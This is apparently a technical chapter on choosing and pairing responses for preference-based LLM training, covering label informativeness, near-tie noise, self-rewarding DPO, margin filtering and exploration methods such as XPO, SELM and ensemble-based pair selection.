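Fresh pairs match what the generator now writes, but it learns almost nothing from some of them. If two answers explain why ice floats in nearly the same words, a labeller's choice between them reveals little about what makes an explanation good. A choice between a correct answer and gibberish also reveals little, because anyone could predict it.

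### The information in one label

Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top f(x,y)$, and let $\Delta=f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)$ be the difference between two responses' features. The labeller picks $y_1$ with probability $p=\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta)$. Statisticians use *Fisher information* to measure how precisely data can determine unknown quantities such as the weights $\theta$. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to reward models. One label contributes

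$$I=p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

which for a single feature is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when labellers split evenly, and it is close to zero when they nearly all agree. Information from independent labels adds up, and a total of $I$ allows a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{I}$ on the estimated weight.

The table applies the formula to the weight of one feature, such as having a worked example, and assumes that developers already know the other weights.

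| Pair | Feature difference | Score gap | $p$ | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| Different, equally good | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 400 |
| Different, one somewhat better | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
| Different, one far better | 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 5,700 |

A pair is informative when its responses differ substantially and the labeller's choice is hard to predict. Labellers split evenly over near-duplicates, but those responses differ too little to be informative. When one response is clearly better, the choice is too easy to predict. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which provides little information about either player.

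An even split is not always most informative, however. In the table, the feature difference stays at 1 while the score gap changes, which is possible because other features can offset the one in the worked example. If the responses differ in only one feature, a larger difference also means a larger score gap, and the information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where labellers pick the better response 92% of the time.

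For two independent responses to a prompt, the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is twice the covariance matrix $V(\pi)$ from the coverage theorem, so a generator whose answers become more alike produces less informative pairs, however careful the labeller is.

### Noise in near-ties

When two responses have almost the same score, a single label is close to a coin toss. With a score gap of 0.1, labellers pick the better response 52.5% of the time, so almost half of such pairs enter the dataset the wrong way round. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives a lower bound on the number of labels that any method needs to decide which of two responses is better. If the gap has size $\delta$ and the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$, the number is at least

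$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For an error rate of 5%, a gap of 0.1 requires at least 324 labels, while a gap of 1 requires at least four, by a slightly tighter version of the bound. One label per pair is therefore too few to settle near-ties individually, and a model can learn much from them only if training pools many similar pairs.

Pooling doesn't remove a systematic bias, though. In Xing's model, the log-odds of the labeller's choice are $b+a\,g$, where $g$ is the score gap the labeller would find after careful thought, $a$ is the attention the labeller pays, and $b$ is a habit such as favouring longer answers. Suppose that $b$ is 0.3 and the longer answer is worse. Labellers choose it about 2% of the time if it is worse by 4, but 55% of the time if it is worse by 0.1. Training on many near-ties therefore teaches the model to write longer answers.

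Labellers may also split evenly between two answers of very different quality if few of them notice an error in one. The Bradley-Terry model treats this as a small score gap, just as it would if the answers were equally good. Near an even split, halving the labeller's attention leaves a quarter of the information. With no attention, the labels are random, and buying more of them doesn't help.

Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose that A is better than B, which is better than C, and that labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

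Xing found patterns of this kind in 15,001 real votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. About 4.2% of the variation was cyclical, meaning that no single set of scores could produce it, whereas sampling noise would be expected to produce 2.5%. Limited attention would explain the excess, but so would differences between voters or between prompts.

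### The decline across rounds

For Llama 2, Meta's annotators rated each preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that included "unsure"). Over the 14 weekly batches, the share of pairs rated negligibly better rose sharply and the share rated significantly better fell, even though the two responses in a pair came from different model variants. Meta attributed the trend to better models, which often produced two answers of equally high quality. Harder prompts may also have contributed, because Meta asked annotators to write more complex prompts over time.

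The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs rated significantly better but only 54.7% of those in the lowest category. Annotators also agreed less with one another when the responses were similar. The later, larger batches therefore contained a greater share of labels that were hard to reproduce.

The decline can be faster when the generator also grades its own responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds using Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, with 5,000 prompts per round. The gap between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by a separate model (GPT-4o-mini), shrank ninefold, and the trained model's internal representations of the two became much more similar. The worst responses had improved along with the best, and preference training also tends to reduce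 the variety of what a model writes.

Wang and colleagues' results show a slowdown, although they describe this as a collapse of training. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after the next three. Its scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench peaked in the third round.

### Why similar pairs starve DPO

The effect on training follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the generator's parameters. Write $m=\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. One pair then pushes the parameters in the direction

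$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w-g_l).$$

At the start of a round that uses the current generator as reference, $m=0$ and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair. Only the difference in brackets varies from pair to pair. If the two responses are nearly identical, its two terms almost cancel. Wang and colleagues bound the difference by a constant times the distance between the model's representations of the two responses, so it goes to zero as the representations converge.

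The bound leaves out the reliability of the label. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of two responses. If labellers prefer the first with probability $p$, the average push at the start of the round is

$$\beta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,(g_1-g_2).$$

The average factor $p-\tfrac12$ is zero when two responses are different but equally good. A single label still produces a full-sized push, but in a random direction. The average factor rises to 0.23 at a score gap of 1 and 0.48 at a gap of 4.

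So a pair can be highly informative about preferences and still give DPO no useful direction on average. The variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, as is the Fisher information. With enough labels to average over, a method can use contested pairs to measure preferences precisely, but with few labels these pairs mainly add noise.

This noise may matter more than the shrinking gradient. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale their updates, so a uniformly smaller gradient need not slow training. For small score gaps, $p-\tfrac12$ is about a quarter of the gap, so if Bradley-Terry scores fell ninefold, as the GPT-4o-mini scores did, the average push would be nine times weaker relative to the noise. Averaging out the noise equally well would then take about 81 times as many pairs.

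Training on similar pairs can also backfire. When two responses share most of their wording, lowering the probability of the rejected one tends to lower that of the chosen one too, an effect researchers call *likelihood displacement*. The generator may end up less likely to write either response.

### Pairing with past and future models

Wang and colleagues propose to keep the two sides of a pair apart by taking them from different stages of training. Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, starts from an initial model $M_0$, which they fine-tuned to answer prompts and to grade answers. Each round, with current generator $M_i$, works as follows:

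1. $M_0$ and $M_i$ each write seven responses to every prompt, and $M_i$ grades all 14.
2. The best response from $M_i$ becomes the chosen one. The worst response from $M_0$ becomes the rejected one, unless $M_i$ has written one that is at least as bad. Prompts where the chosen response does not score higher drop out.
3. DPO on these pairs turns $M_i$ into a temporary successor, $M_f$.
4. $M_f$ writes seven more responses, which $M_i$ grades. If the best of them beats the existing chosen response, it takes its place. The rejected response stays the same.
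5. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from $M_i$, produces $M_{i+1}$.

The anchor has little effect in the first round, when $M_i$ and $M_0$ are the same model and the method only has more responses to choose from. It matters more as the current model diverges from the initial one.

Each round of their method trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested fine-tuning on the model's own best-rated responses, and SPIN, which treats answers from an existing dataset as chosen and the model's own as rejected. The table shows SPIN-Fair, a variant that rejects the lowest-scoring of several responses. GPT-4o judged all the results against responses from a version of GPT-4.

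| Training of Llama-3.1-8B by Wang and colleagues | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | – | 5.96 | 8.73 |
| Fine-tuning on own best responses | 2 | 7.33 | 9.58 |
| SPIN-Fair | 4 | 7.20 | 9.82 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 |
| Self-rewarding with anchored rejections only | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | 2 | 29.44 | 27.94 |

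Almost all of the gain in raw win rate came from the old rejected responses. The temporary successor mainly halved the number of rounds needed to reach that level. The benefit also varied by model. Temporal Self-Rewarding raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 18.1% to 35.9%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

A better labeller helped about as much. When an outside judge with 13 billion parameters graded the responses, ordinary self-rewarding reached 28.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and Temporal Self-Rewarding reached 35.4%. After correction for length, however, the two final models were nearly level, at 19.6% and 19.9%.

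Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give more evidence in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that weaker models can supply useful rejected responses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programs written by GPT-4o, then ran DPO with further GPT-4o programs as the chosen responses. Every rejected program failed at least one test. In all 18 combinations, the trained model programmed better when the rejected programs came from a smaller, frozen model than when they were its own. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.3%.

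Cai and colleagues suggest that a strong model's failures are often near misses. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the essential step wrong. A program that returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, gets that step right and fails only when every number is negative, so penalising it also penalises most of a correct solution.

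Replacing the rejected programs with gibberish of the same length worked less well and, except at 7 billion parameters, helped little more than continued fine-tuning on the chosen programs. Real failures paired with the wrong prompts worked better than gibberish at every model size. These results come from a single DPO stage with a stronger teacher, so they support the anchoring idea but do not test it over multiple rounds.

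Anchoring also creates a risk that a response's source will predict its label, because after a few rounds most chosen responses come from newer models and most rejected ones from the initial model. The *AIR* experiments found that performance fell when source predicted label. Wang and colleagues measured improvements over two to four rounds, so this problem need not cancel the benefit over that span, but longer runs would widen the stylistic difference between chosen and rejected responses.

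### Wider gaps or better chosen responses

The simplest way to widen the gap is to sample more responses and pair the best with the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.7 with seven, 3.5 with 16 and still only about 5.0 with 100. Sampling more responses therefore can't make up for a ninefold fall in the spread of scores. The self-rewarding runs whose gap shrank ninefold were also already pairing the best response with the worst.

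Developers can also set a minimum margin and discard pairs below it. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning behind such filters by dividing UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group, and performance fell as the difference got smaller.

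A fixed margin removes more data as the generator's responses converge. If the score difference between two random responses has a standard deviation of 1, about 62% of pairs exceed a margin of 0.5. If the standard deviation falls to one third, only 13% do. Training then keeps only the prompts on which the generator is still inconsistent and drops the others, even if all the answers to them are poor.

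Pang and colleagues therefore keep the near-ties but don't use them for DPO. They run DPO on the clearer pairs, in order from the largest rating difference to the smallest, and then apply supervised fine-tuning to the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. Supervised fine-tuning needs only a good response to imitate, so it does not matter that the rejected one is almost as good. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The AlpacaEval result was also sensitive to the threshold for moving pairs into supervised fine-tuning. It dropped to 6.5% when pairs with rating differences of up to 1 were moved.

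Meta also kept near-ties when it trained the Llama 2 reward models. It added a margin $\mu$ to the loss, giving $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-\mu)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and $\mu$ is larger for pairs that annotators rated as clearly different. The larger of two margin settings raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, left it almost unchanged on near-ties, and slightly improved the average.

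All these methods act on the gap, but the quality of the chosen response may matter more. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* varied the two separately, using a reward model to score responses from UltraFeedback. When the gap was held roughly constant, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

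A theorem in the same work shows why a shrinking gap can be harmless. Suppose that the chosen responses come from a fixed, good source and that each rejected response is a random sample from the current generator. The generator's probabilities always add up to one, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0.$$

For small $\beta$, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is about one half for all pairs, so the rejected responses contribute almost nothing on average. Training then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for departing from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, DPO in this form reached 37.6%, and plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses reached 35.8%. As the generator improves, the rejected responses improve with it, and training continues until the generator matches the fixed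 source.

Self-rewarding training takes its chosen responses from the current generator, so they have to be better than what that generator typically writes. If the judge can't find better ones, the chosen responses are in effect random samples, like the rejected ones, and the push from training averages to zero.

The theorem does not explain why anchored rejections raised the win rate by more than nine points over four rounds, even though they hardly change the chosen responses within a round. One plausible explanation is that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters most when the gap is very small. The smallest average gap in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* was 1.34 on its reward model's scale, so in none of its datasets were the two responses nearly tied on average. Gains can also accumulate over rounds, because a model that improves in one round writes better chosen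 responses in the next.

### Whether to keep contested pairs

The information formula gives high scores to contested pairs, while margin filters discard them. Much of this conflict comes from using *difficulty* in two senses. A pair may be difficult because labellers disagree about it, or because the generator has not yet learned a distinction that labellers find obvious. A minimum margin on ratings removes the first kind. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) aims to select the second kind by keeping the pairs with the smallest score gap implied by a DPO-trained model and its reference model.

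The two rules can work together. A pair that labellers judge confidently and the generator ranks wrongly has a reliable label and still gets a large weight in the DPO gradient. The implicit gap alone cannot identify these pairs, because mislabelled pairs and genuine near-ties have small gaps too. The pairs that meet both conditions also change each round as the generator changes. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that a pair's usefulness depends on the model and the training setup as well as on the data.

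Pairs that labellers disagree on are worth keeping when a developer can collect many labels and fit a reward model to them, because the formula's advantage for even splits applies in that setting. The case for discarding these pairs, or using only the chosen response, is stronger for DPO with one noisy label per pair. In both settings, the developer has to estimate how labellers would split before paying for labels, usually from a reward model's predicted margin.

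## Choosing which responses to compare

A rule for picking informative pairs can only pick from responses that some model has written. Suppose the best reply to an ambiguous question is to ask what the user meant, but the generator does this only once in 22,000 replies and guesses otherwise. If a clarifying question scores 1 point higher than a guess, the ideal generator for $\beta=0.1$ would ask about half the time, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. A batch of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 responses, and there is a 63% chance that none of them is a clarifying question, in which case the labels provide no evidence that labellers would prefer one.

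*Exploration* means selecting responses for what the model would learn from their labels, even if it currently rates other responses higher. Sampling both responses from the current generator explores only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can fail badly, even without stale data. Their example has one prompt with two possible responses, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. When $\beta$ is below about 0.087, DPO on fresh pairs can remain well short of the optimum for the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons. That is only six comparisons at $\beta=0.05$, but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

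### Adding variety to the samples

The easiest remedy is to make sampling more random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a sampling temperature of $\tau$ changes each token's probability $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. If one token has a probability of 1% and its only alternative 99%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the rarer one to 4.5%. The temperature applies at every step, including those where the unlikely tokens are mistakes, so a high temperature adds errors as well as new kinds of answer.

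Developers can also take the two responses from different models. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic compared models from different points in training, and that Meta also varied the temperature for Llama 2. Another option is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This makes any given response at most $n$ times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling. With $n=16$, a clarifying question that normally appears in one of every 22,000 replies would still appear in at most about one in 1,400.

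### Pairing a best guess with an exploratory response

None of these methods aims at what the existing labels leave unknown. Xiong and colleagues describe one that does, for scores that are weighted sums of known features. Let $\Delta$ again be the difference between two responses' features. The uncertainty about their score gap is proportional to

$$u(\Delta)=\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta},\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labelled pairs}}\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

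where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible. The value is large if few labelled pairs have differed in the same way. With one feature and $\lambda=1$, it is 0.014 after 4,800 pairs that differ in that feature and 0.5 after three. Each round then works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to all the labels so far and compute the generator that is optimal for it. This is the best guess, $\pi_1$.
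2. Find a second generator, $\pi_2$, whose average features differ from those of $\pi_1$ in the most uncertain direction. Its KL divergence from $\pi_1$, multiplied by $\beta$, may not exceed the uncertainty, up to a constant.
3. Draw one response from each generator, label the pair and add it to the data.

Only $\pi_1$ has to be good, because developers never deploy $\pi_2$. If the existing data are diverse, the reference model can replace $\pi_2$. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ features, the method needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels over roughly $d\log d$ rounds, however badly the starting model covers the target.

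No formula gives $u$ for a neural network, so Xiong and colleagues suggest practical substitutes for $\pi_2$: model variants, changed temperatures and best-of-$n$ sampling. These make the two responses differ, but they don't target the difference in the way the proof relies on.

### Optimism bonuses

Optimism is a way to explore without calculating uncertainty. The generator trains as if untested responses were as good as the labels allow. In Exploratory Preference Optimization, or XPO, each round samples one response from the current generator and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model. After labelling, the pair joins all the earlier ones, and the next generator minimises

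$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_{w,i})}{\rho_\theta(y_{l,i})}\Big).$$

The first sum is the bonus, with weight $\alpha$, which lowers the probability of the reference model's usual responses. The second is the DPO loss. The bonus amounts to optimism because the formula for the optimum gives $\beta\log\rho_\theta(\tilde y)=r(x,\tilde y)-V(x)$, where $V(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ is the best achievable value of the training objective on that prompt under the generator's implied scores. For a given score of $\tilde y$, a lower probability means a higher $V(x)$, so the bonus favours generators whose implied scores leave room for something better than the usual response.

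The DPO loss limits the effect of the bonus wherever labels exist. Suppose every pair so far compares two guesses at what the user meant. These labels do not determine how good a clarifying question is, so the bonus can make such questions more probable without increasing the DPO loss much. If labellers later reject them, the DPO loss lowers their probability again.

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs does not depend on how well the starting model covers the target. In a preliminary experiment, XPO also matched other forms of DPO in rounds with considerably fewer labels. The proven number of labels still grows as $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of the scores. For a range of 3, this factor is about 160,000. They describe such exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025)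 later presented an algorithm whose label requirement grows only polynomially with the range.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, tested nearly the same bonus in a method called SELM. They split the UltraFeedback dataset into three parts, one per round. For each prompt, the current model wrote one new response, and a small reward model ranked it against the two in the dataset. The best and worst of the three formed the pair, and the trained model became the reference for the next round. They compared SELM with DPO run in rounds on the same data, after tuning DPO's settings by grid search. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

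| Round | Zephyr-7B, DPO | Zephyr-7B, SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.4 | 15.4 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 33.2 | 34.7 |

The bonus made no visible difference in the first two rounds. In the third, DPO levelled off or declined while SELM kept improving, ending 1.5 to 2 points ahead. This pattern would fit SELM delaying convergence on a few kinds of answer, but one late gap on each of two models is weak evidence. The weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning, because SELM behaved like DPO when $\alpha$ was very small and became less effective when it was large.

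### Choosing the other response

A bonus makes untested responses more likely, but what we learn from a label also depends on the other response in the pair. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives two small examples in which optimism leads to useless pairs.

The first concerns VPO, a related method that draws both responses from the current generator. A prompt has three possible responses, one of which scores 1 point more than the other two, and the starting model gives all three equally often. With probability $(2/3)^2$, or 44%, the first pair leaves out the best response. It is then uncertain how the other two compare with the best one, and optimism inflates both of their scores. The generator keeps producing only those two, and comparing them gives no information about the best one. With a probability of at least 16%,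 this lasts for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$.

XPO avoids this problem by drawing one response from the reference model, but that fails if the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a response that scores 0, and two rare responses score 10 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rare responses beat the common one in 99.995% and 99.966% of comparisons. The weaker of the two loses to the common response only about once in 3,000 comparisons, so telling them apart by comparing each with it takes thousands of labels. In direct comparisons, the better one beats the other 88% of the time.

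Li and Yan instead draw one response from the current generator and one from the previous round's, and measure the bonus relative to the current generator. The comparison response therefore improves along with the generator. Their bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt T$ for small $\beta$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. However, the proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and the bound includes a term that grows with the square of the list's length. For text, that list contains every possible response, so the result supports the pairing rule but doesn't give a usable estimate of how many labels are needed.

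### When preferences have no single score

All these bonuses rely on a score for each response, which cyclical preferences rule out. *Nash preference optimization* drops the score and treats alignment as a game between two generators:

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\;P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$ is the probability that labellers prefer a response from $\pi_1$ to one from $\pi_2$. The solution is a generator that no other generator can beat when the penalties are included. Practical methods approach this solution in rounds by training the current generator on comparisons of its own responses.

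*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this has the same weakness as DPO on fresh pairs. In some cases INPO, a standard method of this kind, needs a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$ before it makes progress. The rare responses that matter here include those that would beat the current generator, because its weaknesses stay hidden until an opponent exploits them.

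Their remedy, ENPO, adds an *explorer*, a second generator trained to find opponents in poorly covered parts of the game. Each round, one response in a pair comes from an earlier version of the generator and the other from the explorer. The algorithm estimates how often each response would beat the current generator, then trains the next generator to fit those estimates. An extra term, opposite in sign to XPO's bonus, raises the probability of the generator's own recent responses. This term only steadies the update, and exploration comes from the explorer.

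Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a simplified version, which, using the same amount of compute, beat the score-based and Nash methods they compared it with.

### A sampler designed in advance

The methods above all decide what to explore during training. Kim and colleagues, whose coverage theorem explains the advantage of fresh data, show that much of the exploration can be planned before training starts. Their sampler uses *G-optimal design*, a technique from experimental statistics that chooses how often to test each option to minimize the greatest uncertainty about any option. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as having a worked example, the optimal design includes it in half of the responses. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 5,000 then differ in that feature, compared with 198 when only 1%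 of responses have it.

The algorithm has a planning stage and two rounds:

1. For each prompt, compute the optimal distribution over possible responses.
2. Compute how often to use each prompt, by a similar calculation over all prompts and responses.
3. Build a batch with half its pairs from this design and half from the current generator on ordinary prompts. Label them and run DPO.
4. Repeat step 3 once with the new generator.

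Two rounds are enough. The design's half of the first batch limits the error in every direction of feature space, so the first trained generator already covers the target well. In the second batch, that generator's own responses provide precise information about the features that matter for the target. The theorem requires batches of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is now the starting model's maximum distance from the target, and this size does not depend on coverage. If coverage grows as $e^R$ and $R=15$, plain sampling needs batches of at least 3.3 million pairs. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the design needs about 22,500 per round, ignoring constants and the number of features. The comparison is rough because the two theorems measure distance differently.

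The planning stage is the obstacle because it requires known features, a separate calculation for every prompt, and a search over all possible responses. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the per-prompt calculation can be avoided, and their main experiments test plain sampling without the design. A developer could apply the design to a few dozen sampled candidates per prompt, but it could not select the clarifying question if none of the candidates contained it.

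### Choosing pairs under a labelling budget

Generating responses costs much less than having people judge them, so developers can sample many responses and pay for labels on only a few pairs. Eight responses to a prompt form 28 possible pairs, and 16 form 120. The information formula gives higher scores to pairs whose label is hard to predict. But the reward model may predict 50% either because it has learned from many labels that the two responses are equally good or because it has no relevant data.

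An *ensemble* of reward models, trained on the same labels from different random starting parameters, can separate the two cases. If every member predicts 50%, the standard deviation of the predictions is zero and another label would change little. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 40 percentage points and one label would be evidence against half of the ensemble.

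*Thompson sampling* instead picks a member of the ensemble at random, takes the response that this member scores highest, and repeats the step with another member to get the second response. A response enters the comparison only if some member scores it highest, so the method collects few labels on responses that every member scores poorly. Choosing by variance may select two bad responses whose order is uncertain.

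In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested variance-based selection at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. To avoid training 100 full reward models, they attached 100 small networks to one shared model, which increased its parameter count by less than 5%. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses and sent the labeller the pair whose predicted label varied most across the 100 networks. They updated both the reward model and the generator after every 64 labels.

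In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

This method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000, a saving of more than tenfold. The offline version drew all its responses from the starting model, so the saving reflects both fresh data and the choice of pairs. An online version that compared two of the 16 responses at random also beat offline training, and choosing by variance did better still, but the researchers don't report how many labels selection alone saved. They say earlier work on exploration achieved two- to fivefold savings on narrower sets of prompts.

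Both online versions also needed an *affirmative nudge*, the researchers' term for a small positive constant added to every training signal the generator receives. Before this constant is added, the signal for a response is $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in its pair. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed during training, and lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse.

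A larger reward model, trained on human choices, supplied all the labels and judged the final win rates. The test therefore cannot show whether the generator learned to exploit that model's errors, or whether the method would save as many human labels. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this relies on extending the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for.

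### Small margins, and when to spend the budget

Selecting pairs by predicted margin is simpler than using an ensemble. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used the margin implied by DPO, which is the absolute difference in $\log\rho_\theta$ between the two responses. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 labelled pairs, sampled eight responses to each new prompt, and used the reward model PairRM instead of human labellers.

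Pairs with small margins gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then pairs with large margins. This held both when selecting one of the 28 pairs for each prompt and when selecting from the whole dataset. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins beat training on all 20,000. The model ranked only 54–55% of the small-margin pairs correctly, compared with 61–63% of the large-margin ones, so the margin indicated which pairs it had yet to learn.

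The advantage persisted over three rounds of 5,000 labels each. The win rate rose every round with small-margin pairs, but with random pairs it rose for a round or two and then fell.

These results are compatible with the case for discarding near-ties, because Yang and colleagues select pairs with small margins under the generator, not under the labeller. PairRM is also more consistent than a crowd of people, so its labels on these pairs were less noisy than human labels would be. Large margins may work better at the very start of training. Yang and colleagues cite a method for untrained base models with very few labels that selects large-margin pairs, on the grounds that they produce larger updates.

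They also tested when to spend the budget, using 30,000 prompts over three rounds. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's responses.

| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Judged by PairRM (%) | Judged by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

They recommend using more of the budget in the early rounds, because a better first model writes better responses for the later ones. Both judges ranked the rising budget last but disagreed about first place. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of more than 1 point, so the table gives little reason to prefer a falling budget to a constant one. The coverage theory suggests using large batches both early and late, which none of the three schedules does.

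### When plain sampling is enough

Kim and colleagues object that most exploration methods require developers to optimise complex and often impractical objectives, while DPO on fresh responses already improves coverage from round to round. Both sides accept that plain sampling fails if the first batch is too small to contain the responses that matter, but they disagree about how often this happens. A few thousand pairs are plenty for a kind of answer that appears once in 100 responses, but too few for the clarifying question.

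For tone and general helpfulness, a model probably gives good answers often enough after supervised fine-tuning that exploration adds little. The SELM results fit this view. Over three rounds on Llama-3, ordinary DPO added about 10 points and the exploration bonus another 1.5. Exploration helps more with answers that a model almost never produces, such as an unusual proof, but these would barely affect scores on general chat benchmarks.

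Bonuses also have practical weaknesses. XPO's bonus is a single extra term, but it makes the training problem non-convex, so training can get stuck short of the optimum that the proof assumes it finds. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ falls, which is also where plain sampling is least adequate. In a real network, the probability that the bonus takes from ordinary responses may also go to garbled text.

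Selecting responses by uncertainty has a similar drawback. Reward models' scores are likely to differ most on text unlike their training data, and such text includes nonsense and answers in the wrong language as well as new ideas. Asghari and colleagues limited this risk by drawing 16 samples from the current generator, allowing only the five most likely tokens at each step, and selecting among those samples. This keeps nonsense rare but also excludes many of the unusual responses that exploration is meant to find.

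An uncertain pair may also be too hard for people to judge, such as two long proofs with different subtle errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they count all labels equally, although some pairs take annotators more effort than others. A reward model did the labelling in their experiments and in those on SELM and Gemma, so none of them measured this effort. If annotators take three times as long on each selected pair, needing a tenth as many labels only reduces their work to about a third. If they guess instead, the selected pairs add mostly noise. A developer can check for both problems by giving several annotators the same mix of selected and random pairs, then comparing how long they take and how often they agree on each kind.

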